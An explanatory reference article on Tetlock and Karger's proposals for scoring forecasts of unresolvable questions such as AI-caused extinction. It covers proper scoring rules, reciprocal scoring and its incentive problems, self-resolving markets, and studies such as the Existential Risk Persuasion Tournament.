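# Tetlock and Karger's proposals for eliciting judgment on long-run AI questions that cannot be scored

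## Why can forecasts of extinction not be scored, and what did the 2022 report propose?

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, played a leading part in turning such contests into a research tool. Scoring requires known outcomes, but for some of the most important questions about advanced AI, these will not be available in time. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is an unresolvable question, because the answer will come too late to score the forecasters or nobody will be left to record it.

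*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out a plan for getting useful judgments on questions that cannot be scored. It proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict the judgments of other skilled forecasters, and tying distant risks to questions that resolve within a few years. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published the report, which covers existential risk in general, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Karger and Tetlock have since continued the work at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

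### How tournaments reward accuracy

For a 2005 book, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Results were more encouraging in a tournament sponsored from 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions about matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that their entry, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Some of the experts whom the project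 consulted expected the superforecasters' luck to run out, but their performance held up from one year to the next.

These successes came on questions that IARPA had chosen to get rapid feedback. The questions would resolve soon and concerned events that its question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody had tested whether superforecasters keep their advantage on very rare events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the advantage to shrink toward zero.

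Tournaments of this kind use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they really believe. IARPA used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the version that Karger and colleagues give, the score is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 if she reports 70%, 0.60 if she reports 100%, and 0.50 if she reports 50%. In general, reporting p when she believes q adds 2(p − q)² to her expected score, so she does best by reporting q.

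### Why this breaks down for extinction

If one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%, their estimates differ by a factor of about eight, which should matter a good deal to anyone setting a budget. Both figures are close to ones that real forecasters gave later in 2022 for extinction caused by AI.

If humanity survives, the 3% forecaster scores 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 and the 0.38% forecaster scores 0.00003, a tiny difference on a scale from 0 to 2. Raising a forecast from 60% to 61% on an oil-price question that resolves "yes" improves the score by about nine times that difference.

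Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which of the two forecasters was more credible. One gave survival a probability of 97%, the other 99.62%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more strongly one view predicted what happened, would be 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially found the forecasters equally credible should therefore end at roughly 50.7% to 49.3% in favor of the second. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than a hundred independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no".

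If humanity does not survive, nobody receives a score. This is worse than a weak signal, because a forecaster who cares only about her score can receive it only if extinction did not happen, and in that case the best possible forecast is zero. The Brier score is proper when forecasts are scored on both outcomes. Since extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, a person who believes the risk is 3% and a person who believes it is 30% have the same selfish reason to write down 0%.

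### Logarithmic scoring, and the case against a thumb on the scale

Many events that matter to existential risk are rare but would leave survivors who could score the forecasts. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is one example. For such events, Karger and colleagues recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, ln(f), which has a maximum of 0 and no lower limit.

Suppose that such an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 1.9602 and 1.9996, so the second forecaster's penalty is larger by only 2% of the scale, although her probability was a hundred times lower. Under the logarithmic rule the scores are −4.6 and −9.2, so her penalty is double. The difference between the rules is greatest for a forecaster who calls the event impossible. She receives the maximum Brier penalty of 2 and can recover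 over later questions, but she could never recover from her logarithmic score of minus infinity.

The switch is sensible, but it doesn't help in the survival case above, where the scores of the 3% and 0.38% forecasters would differ only by the logarithm of the same weak likelihood ratio. It also puts great weight on the digits that people state least reliably. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in a survey of the public that accompanied FRI's later tournament, asking about extinction in odds rather than percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large.

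Some scholars argue that scoring should penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real threat to the species is much worse than raising a false alarm. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would reward forecasters for overstating the risk. Suppose an organiser multiplied the Brier penalty by ten whenever the feared event happened. A forecaster who believed the risk was 1% would then do best by reporting about 9%. A policy-maker who did not know about the multiplier would be misled, and one who did could only work back to the 1% that the organiser could have asked for directly.

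Tetlock and Karger think policy-makers should weigh a missed catastrophe against a false alarm after they receive unbiased forecasts and before they settle their priorities. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. Skewed scoring rules would confuse forecasters, and the field would lose credibility once people noticed.

They describe proper scoring rules as treating overestimates and underestimates alike, which is slightly inaccurate because the logarithmic rule does not. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 1% expects to lose about twelve times as much by reporting 0.01% as by reporting 1.99%, though both are equally far from her belief. But she still expects to score best by reporting 1%, which is the property their argument relies on.

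### Rigour, relevance and the silver standard

Better scoring formulas do not remove the main difficulty, which Karger and colleagues describe as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year's naval skirmishes in the South China Sea is rigorous, since everyone will soon agree on the answer, but its bearing on human survival is debatable. A question about extinction by 2100 is directly relevant, but nobody can score it. They propose asking both kinds of question and judging each kind by a different standard.

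The 2022 report calls objective metrics, which compare forecasts with outcomes, the "gold standard". Intersubjective metrics, the "silver standard", measure how well someone predicts other people's judgments, and researchers can use them where there is no outcome to observe. These judgments might concern the probability of a remote event, the soundness of an explanation, or whether a question is worth asking.

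Their preferred intersubjective metric is reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other team's median answer. Forecasters can learn within days how well they anticipated the other team's 25-year forecast of an engineered pandemic. The proposal includes a technical appendix on the game theory problem of whether such a contest gives people a reason to report what they believe.

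Karger and colleagues write that a silver-standard, or intersubjective, metric is credible only if it shows statistical value in three respects. It should reduce noise (random scatter among estimates or excessive swings over time), reduce bias (systematic distortion), and improve the prediction of objective indicators of the truth.

Some of these tests are more demanding than others. Noise is easy to reduce, since forecasters who all copied the same number would show none. Bias is hard to establish without independent evidence of the right answer, because a lean in one direction is an error only if the truth lies elsewhere. Validation therefore depends mostly on predicting objective indicators. Researchers can check those predictions only on questions that have already resolved, so a metric that does well on questions about 2024 could still be worthless for 2100.

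### Four uses of reciprocal scoring

The plan applies reciprocal scoring four times over, with each use feeding the next.

The proposal starts with shadowing, the authors' term for pairing every long-run question with a second one about what the other team's median answer will be. The authors admit that forecasters may well find this redundant, but argue that the second question provides the quick feedback people need in order to learn, and makes forecasters accountable for judgments they could otherwise make carelessly. They therefore predict that as questions reach further into the future, accuracy will decline more slowly under reciprocal scoring than under objective scoring. In 2022 this was a hypothesis, and the curves they drew to illustrate it contain no data.

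Shadowing depends on having good questions, so the next task is to choose them. Teams build conditional trees, which are branching sets of near-term questions with an estimate of the distant outcome's probability on each branch. A separate team of accurate forecasters tries to predict those estimates. Because this is hard, the authors suggest that teams first practise on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare a team's questions with the best possible ones.

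Then come explanations. A bare "42%" persuades few policy-makers, and a forecaster can be right for bad reasons. In a hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament, teams exchange their reasoning and earn credit when it improves the other side's accuracy. The measure is the average, over everyone who read an explanation, of

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

where p is the reader's forecast beforehand, Δ is the change after reading, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 40% to 60%. If the event happens, its author gains 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If it does not, she loses 0.20. Eloquence in a bad cause thus counts against a team. So does strategic exaggeration, such as overstating the pace of extreme weather to build support for a carbon tax.

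This is the most attractive of the four uses because scoring against outcomes discourages persuaders from misleading people. But the need for outcomes also means it cannot be applied directly to the question that prompted the exercise. The formula requires a value for y, the outcome, so an argument about extinction in 2100 can be scored only on what it implies about events that resolve sooner.

The last use is ranking policies. Teams estimate how far each policy would lower a risk if a government adopted it immediately, and they predict the other team's estimates. Immediate adoption is unrealistic, but assuming it lets teams judge a policy's effect without also predicting when politicians would act. In an ordinary conditional forecast, a steep carbon tax might look useless only because governments would not pass one until Florida was under water.

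The 2022 report proposes that teams state the absolute risk reduction, which is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy minus its probability with the policy. The report's printed equation reverses the two terms. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 removes a hundred times as much risk as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, though the relative reduction is the same. Policy-makers can then divide the absolute reduction by the policy's cost, but they also need to consider their budget. Suppose a $1 million policy cuts risk by 1%, a $100 million policy cuts it by 2% and a $1 billion policy cuts it by 5%. The $1 million policy reduces risk by far the most per dollar, but an official with $100 million to spend on only one of them should still choose the $100 million policy.

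Here the silver standard cannot be checked against real outcomes, because nobody will observe what would have happened had a government adopted a policy that it did not adopt. Two teams may also agree because they share a misconception. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these tournaments as resting on shakier foundations than the persuasion contests. Their remedy is to have teams work from the trees and explanations that did best earlier, which helps only to the extent that those were sound.

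### The illustrative gain

How much might all this be worth? The authors imagine a policy-maker who faces a 10% risk that a biological catastrophe will wipe out humanity by 2100. She asks a trusted expert to choose a policy, and the policy cuts the risk to 8%, a gain of 2 percentage points. They then suppose that each use of reciprocal scoring multiplies that gain. Starting from the policy rankings and working backward, the factors are 1.2 for the rankings, 1.25 for better explanations, 1.1 for better questions and 1.3 for better forecasts:

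0.02 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 0.043

The risk falls by 4.3 points to 5.7% with the method, compared with 8% without it. By the report's estimate, the extra 2.3-point reduction would save an expected 23 million lives out of a billion.

They also call these effect sizes "guesswork", which is fair, because no experiment supports any of the four factors. The total also depends on the assumption that the policy-maker acts on what she learns. Halving each of the four improvements would reduce the total to about 3.0 points. If badly built trees subtracted 30% instead of adding 10%, the total would be 2.7 points. Even that would count as 7 million expected lives, because with a billion lives at stake almost any positive guess produces a very large number.

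## Does paying forecasters to predict each other make them report what they believe?

Every use of reciprocal scoring in the 2022 plan depends on forecasters reporting what they believe, although the organisers pay them to predict someone else's answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the right ground rules make the two tasks coincide. Their argument works for the model they chose, but problems arise because that model leaves out the information that all forecasters already share.

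### The procedure and its ancestors

Organisers randomly split proven forecasters into two teams and keep the teams from communicating with each other. Members of each team share evidence and argue, and then each person submits a forecast. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If that median is 4%, a forecast of 6% is off by 2 points and a forecast of 10% is off by 6, so the penalty for the second is nine times as large.

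The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring also predict a group's answers, but the group is chosen for its accuracy rather than being an arbitrary crowd.

Later methods were designed to get honest answers without rewarding conformity. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser uses a statistical model to turn each person's report into a forecast of another person's report, and pays for the accuracy of that forecast. A diner who disliked a popular restaurant can earn the most by saying so, even if she expects the next diner to like it. However, the organiser must know how people's opinions are correlated.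 Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how common each answer will be. It rewards answers that prove more common than respondents collectively predicted. Reciprocal scoring is much easier to run, because it asks for a single number and needs no statistical model, but it again pays people for agreement.

### Three forecasters and a prize

Karger and his co-authors illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

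If all three answer 0 and Bob alone switches to 500 million, the answers no longer match and he loses the prize, so he stays at 0. The same reasoning applies if everyone starts at 100 million or at 500 million. All three outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own answer. The organiser can't simply reward the careful answer, because she ran the contest to find out what it was.

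The bad equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one player, say Anna, will work hard whatever the others do, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same number. Bob can then see that an answer of 0 will never match Anna's. As long as the prize is worth more than the work, he and Charlie both do the modelling, and the only equilibrium left is the one where everyone answers 500 million. Bob and Charlie don't need to know which player is the hard worker, and the argument holds for any number of players.

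However, it does not carry over to the payment rule that Tetlock and Karger recommend, which uses the median. Anna alone can spoil a prize that requires unanimity, but she cannot move the median. If the eleven other people on her team answer 0, the median is 0 whatever she answers, so a forecaster on the opposing team who cares only about the prize should answer 0 as well. Tetlock and Karger use the median to limit the influence of outliers, but on a lazy team it also limits the influence of a conscientious forecaster.

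It is also hard to believe that effort leads everyone to the same number on AI questions, because serious forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of eight.

### The formal model

A more general model, which the authors adapted from the economists David Myatt and Chris Wallace, allows any number as an answer. Let θ be the best possible forecast, which nobody observes. A forecaster spends effort e and receives a signal that equals θ plus random error with variance 1/e, so more effort buys a more precise signal. She then reports a forecast f. Her utility is

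U = −a(f − θ)² − p(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the mean of everyone's forecasts, C(e) is the cost of effort, a is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and p is the size of the prize for agreement. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives her best response:

f = [a × (her estimate of θ) + p × (her estimate of f̄)] / (a + p)

The 2021 paper omits the division by a + p, which Karger and colleagues restored in the 2022 report.

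Suppose her signal is 11 and everybody else reports their own signal. In a large group the errors cancel, so f̄ equals θ, and 11 is her best guess of both. She therefore reports 11 whatever the values of a and p. A larger prize only gives her a reason to work harder for a better signal, so the authors recommend large prizes.

This result requires forecasters to care at least a little about the truth. If a were zero, everyone could add 10 to their signal, or everyone could report 7, and nobody would gain by stopping. Any positive a rules these out because each forecaster would move her report back toward her own estimate.

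The model's other essential assumption, stated in a footnote, is that θ has an "improper prior", which treats every possible value as equally likely before forecasters receive their signals. Forecasters then have no common starting point, and each forecaster's signal is her best guess both of the truth and of what others will say. Real forecasters share starting points such as base rates, well-known surveys and the medians of earlier tournaments.

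### Adding an estimate that everyone shares

The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Suppose all forecasters see a public estimate y, and each also has a private signal x. An honest forecaster reports kx + (1 − k)y, where k is the weight that her private evidence deserves. Now suppose everyone else reports wx + (1 − w)y, using their own signals, for some weight w. The mean of their reports will be wθ + (1 − w)y. She doesn't know θ, so she replaces it with her honest estimate, and her prediction of the mean puts weight wk on her own signal. Her best response then gives her signal a weight of (ak + pwk)/(a + p). In equilibrium this must equal w, which gives

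w = ak / (a + p(1 − k))

If k is 1, there is effectively no public estimate, and w is also 1, as in the paper's result. If the prize is zero, w equals k and she is honest. Otherwise, w is smaller than k and shrinks as the prize grows.

The table sets a at 1, the public estimate at 1 and the private signal at 11.

| Weight private evidence deserves (k) | Prize for agreement (p) | Equilibrium weight (w) | Honest report | Equilibrium report |
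|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.47 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.98 | 9 | 0.83 | 10.8 | 9.3 |

In the row with k = 0.5 and p = 9, the forecaster believes the answer is 6. But she expects other people to adjust their own signals toward the public estimate, so she predicts that their honest answers will average 3.5. If they reason the same way about her, they will report lower numbers, and she should too. This process continues until it settles at 1.9.

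Few people would follow that regress to its end. But a forecaster who assumed that everyone else was honest, and thought no further, would still report 3.75 instead of 6, so honesty is not an equilibrium here even among people who trust one another. The size of the distortion in practice would depend on *a*, which nobody has measured.

A larger prize also doesn't reliably make a forecaster put in more effort. In this model, her benefit from slightly reducing the variance of her private signal is proportional to (a + p)w². With no public estimate, this expression equals a + p, which rises with the prize. With a public estimate, k = 0.5 and a = 1, it falls from 0.25 when there is no prize to 0.08 when p = 9.

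Economists reached the same formula long before reciprocal scoring. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want to be right but also want to match each other, with central-bank announcements in mind. Their equilibrium weight is the same as w, apart from notation. They found that rational people overreact to public information and have less reason to acquire private information when that takes money or effort. They also point out that private errors cancel in a large group but the error in the public estimate does not.

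Recruiting more forecasters would therefore not help. If the truth were 11, the average of a thousand reports in the 1.9 case would still be about 1.9. The reports would also have only 9% of the spread of the underlying signals, compared with 50% under honest reporting, and this narrower spread would count as noise reduction by the 2022 report's standard.

The model comes from Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012), in which players choose among several sources of information. Myatt and Wallace found that players attend to the clearest sources even when those are not very accurate. A famous published probability of AI catastrophe is much clearer than a technical argument that every reader interprets differently.

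Waggoner and Chen (2014) make a more general case in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They studied schemes that pay two people according to how closely their answers match, and proved that there is always an equilibrium in which both report only what is common knowledge between them. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" because her partner may not know the species. The players may even give an answer that both know is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%, but B can come about in two ways. The first player can always tell A from B. The second recognises the rarer kind of B but cannot tell the more common kind from A, and so leans toward A when he sees either. When the rarer kind occurs, both know that the answer is B. But the first player thinks the second is probably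 unsure, and answers A to match him. The second anticipates this, so both answer A every time.

Reciprocal scoring shares this weakness with other schemes. Waggoner and Chen also proved that no scheme without access to the truth can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge unless there are restrictions on what people know and how their information is related. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives such a restriction for high-or-low answers. Paying people when their answers match supports honesty if each signal makes it more likely than not that the other person has the same signal. A forecaster with unusual evidence of danger would often expect the other person to have a different signal.

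### The failures the authors foresee

"Reciprocal Scoring: A Method for Forecasting Unanswerable Questions" (2021) discusses four ways forecasters might report something other than what they believe, and offers a remedy for each. It does not claim that the method can stop every dishonest forecaster.

A forecaster who expects the other team to be biased might copy the bias. For example, if she assumes that her opponents are China hawks who exaggerate the risk of biological war, she might exaggerate it too. The remedy is to recruit superforecasters, so that each team expects the other to be accurate. Scott Alexander (2021) observes in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that everyone must be good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it. Even that may not be enough, because people can respect each other's records and still disagree. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI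 is 3%, but knows that superforecasters tend to say about 0.4%, earns more by writing 0.4%.

Private information is a harder problem, because a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language gains by ignoring it unless she thinks the other team has found it too. Tetlock and Karger propose large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

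The formula for w supports the claim that large teams help. In the last row of the table, 50 people pool independent signals, each worth as much as the public estimate, and the report recovers to 9.3, compared with an honest report of 10.8. But both calculations depend on independence. If the 50 opponents read the same newsletters and search in the same language, they may be no more likely to find the article than five independent searchers, and the chance that they all miss it is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. Whoever finds it must also persuade half her team before the median moves. And some of the most relevant evidence about AI is confidential to the companies that build it, so an outside team of any size has almost no chance of finding that evidence.

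To discourage laziness, organisers recruit people who value their reputation for rigour, require them to contribute visibly to team discussions, and hold contests in which outside judges rate their written reasoning for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. These measures seem sensible, but none is part of the scoring rule. The organisers are in effect rewarding effort directly, and so admitting that the prize for agreement may not elicit it. On a question about 2100, the judges can check the facts in an argument but not its conclusion.

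Two friends on opposite teams could collude by agreeing on a number and skipping the work. Tetlock and Karger would keep team membership anonymous, monitor discussions, and use more than two teams or score people against randomly chosen opponents. Alexander doubts that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, though he adds that most tournaments can be cheated and still work. Superforecasters are also a small group, and many have worked together before, which could make collusion easier. The bigger weakness is that forecasters can coordinate without communicating. Both teams could settle on a well-known published estimate, which anonymity would not prevent and monitoring would not detect.

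### A better-informed reference

Karger later helped design a scheme that deals with some of these problems. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) accept in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that paying people for agreement with a peer does not generally make them report what they believe. A forecaster shifts her report toward the belief they both started with if the peer cannot see it, as in the derivation above, and may try to mislead him if he can.

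In their example of misleading, a market starts at 50%. A forecaster's evidence supports 49%, but she could have received evidence supporting 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing. If she honestly reports 49%, he reports about the same, and she scores −0.693 on a scale where 0 is best. If she reports 99%, he believes her, and she scores −0.055. She has a strong reason to lie because the scoring rule rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement.

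The solution is to score her against someone who knows much more than she does. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and report their own probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last person to report becomes the reference, since he has seen the whole history. The organiser pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters, whose reports came too close to the end, and pays everyone else

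r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q is her forecast, q′ is the one just before it, and r is the final forecast. Suppose the previous forecast was 50% and the final one is 70%. She earns 0.082 for reporting 70%, 0.061 for 60%, and nothing for repeating 50%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest and enough informed people report between her and the end of the sequence. The later forecasters' independent evidence outweighs the influence of a false report. Everyone reporting the same number is still an equilibrium, but it pays zero to everyone scored this way except the first forecaster, whereas a plain reward for matching would pay the maximum.

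The number of forecasters needed depends mainly on how informative each one is. Suppose every forecaster has a yes-or-no signal that points the right way 70% of the time. The paper's bound guarantees that, with about 45 later signals, the final forecast a forecaster expects is within one percentage point of her true belief. If signals are right only 55% of the time, the number is about 460. One point is too coarse for extinction from AI, where 0.4% and 3% are very different answers. A tolerance of a tenth of a point would take about 70 of the stronger signals or 920 of the weaker ones.

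The proof also assumes that participants are perfectly rational, are indifferent to risk, and share a starting probability, and that their signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. The authors point out that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. But independence is doubtful when most people's evidence about AI comes from the same few reports and model releases. They leave it to later work to account for participants' effort, and call tests with real forecasters the most important next step.

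In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, Peter McCluskey (2024) worries about manipulation. In an ordinary market, someone who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to whoever pushes it back. If the market's own price decides the payout, those who push back cannot count on that profit. McCluskey considers closing the market at random an important improvement because a manipulator cannot know who will be last. If M of N traders are manipulating, he puts the chance of a distorted payout at M/N. This looks optimistic, since an earlier manipulator can also shift the final forecast. In the equilibrium Srinivasan and colleagues describe, later participants believe any report that an honest person could have made.

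McCluskey also questions whether enough honest traders would take part if everyone were certain that the truth would never decide the payout. He finds it more plausible that they would if there is even a very small chance that it will. The scheme suits questions on which evidence keeps accumulating, because today's forecasters then have a reason to anticipate what better-informed people will think. He expects evidence about AI risk to keep accumulating in many scenarios, but a market on whether AI will destroy humanity would be biased against scenarios in which AI does so before anyone learns anything new.

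## Have forecasts scored against other forecasters proved accurate?

Theory alone cannot settle how far real forecasters drift toward a shared estimate. Before 2021 there was little evidence. In a contest that Court and colleagues described in a 2018 paper, 167 people predicted each other's guesses about the box-office takings of new films, but there was no control group. Karger and colleagues then ran two studies.

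### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, members of the public, recruited through the survey site Prolific, forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away. These included COVID-19 cases, the price of Brent crude, the temperature in Sydney and the day's earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave five numbers, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

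The researchers randomly assigned members of the public to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal scoring group, the same prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to the superforecasters' average. Members of the control group entered a lottery for the prizes, whatever they forecast.

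The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better. All the medians are negative because a few very bad forecasts raise the mean.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
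| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, the main measure, chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups' results of −0.52 and −0.53 (p = 0.40). Both groups clearly beat the controls. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey, with medians of 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring and 41 under Brier scoring. The median for the controls was 37 minutes.

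The experiment did not detect a difference between reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring (p = 0.40), but it does not rule one out. The group means were −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and −0.18 for Brier scoring, and the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.07 to 0.19. The Brier group's advantage over the controls was 0.18, so the means are compatible with equal performance and also with reciprocal scoring providing none of that benefit. The medians, which outliers affect less, are more favorable to reciprocal scoring.

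Across all five estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). This result deserves less weight than it seems to, because the measure is poor. It adds up the squared distances between the five estimates and the outcome, so a forecaster who is unsure can still lower her expected error by moving all five toward her best guess. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so the gap may reflect greater confidence more than better judgment.

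A bigger limit is that the superforecasters on the reference panel were themselves competing to be right about 30 June, although the reciprocal scoring group was told that the superforecasters' scores depended on matching other superforecasters. Participants were therefore trying to match forecasts tied to a real outcome, which no panel on human extinction can provide. The scoring was also not fully reciprocal, since the superforecasters did not have to predict the public's forecasts.

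Most participants in the reciprocal scoring group seem to have treated the task as ordinary forecasting. Their median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. The instructions encouraged this by telling them that accuracy was the best way to win. Experienced forecasters might behave differently if they know each other's habits and face a question with a well-known published answer.

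### Two teams that agreed about COVID-19

The other study was closer to what the 2022 report proposes. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die from COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. Reciprocal scoring determined each forecaster's bonus.

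The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020. For 2021 it was 0.85, though the forecasters considered only five of the 13 options for that year. Together they expected a bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

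Their forecasts of the death toll were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had died that year by late September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths in 2021. This was only one pandemic, and good forecasters can be unlucky. But the contest would have paid the same bonuses whatever the death toll, because the scoring didn't depend on it.

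The policy estimates are harder to check. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found some support for it. A European study, for example, also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones. That may be right, but differences in definition could be used to explain away almost any mismatch. Both teams had also drawn on published epidemiological models and news reports, so they could have agreed even if those sources were wrong.

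Afterwards, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. Seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven also gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. Such distortions are likely when people share a public estimate. A 15% adjustment is small compared with an eightfold disagreement about extinction, but forecasters of COVID-19 deaths, unlike forecasters of extinction, had new data every day to correct their estimates.

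### Markets that settle on their own prices

Philosophers and economists have tested a similar idea with markets. An ordinary information market pays traders according to what happens in the world, whereas a self-resolving market pays them according to its own closing price, and they don't know in advance when it will close. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argued that traders would still bet on the question as written, because everyone needs something to coordinate on and the content of the question is the only thing everyone is sure to notice.

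A small study compared markets that were identical except that half resolved on outcomes and half on prices. Trading was similar in both, but only six people took part, and the paper describes the study as underpowered. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) later compared the two types of market again. Prices in matched pairs of markets moved together more closely than prices in random pairs, and the two types were practically equivalent in average accuracy.

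*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews methods of this kind sceptically, and likens a self-resolving market to a bubble with no fundamental value. It also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which called 75% of the results correctly. The organisers paid out on final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected real results to decide their winnings.

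On short-run questions, Ahlstrom-Vij's data should count for more than the bubble argument. However, researchers can measure accuracy only on questions that have answers, and on those questions the answer is an obvious thing for traders to coordinate on. On extinction by 2100, traders might find a well-known survey result just as obvious to coordinate on. Both experiments also predate Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme, which scores people against a better-informed forecaster, so they don't test it.

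### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) applied intersubjective scoring to forecasts of extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Another FRI summary gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is consistent with the table.

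Over four stages, participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers scored them on how well they predicted those two groups' answers.

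In the 2021 studies, a single number served as both belief and prediction. The XPT asked for the two separately, so someone who thought the risk was 3% could say so and still predict that the superforecasters would put it at 0.4%. This removes the main temptation to lie, but the reciprocal score does not directly reward forecasters for getting their own forecasts right, and someone could win by predicting her colleagues' answers perfectly while thinking very little about AI.

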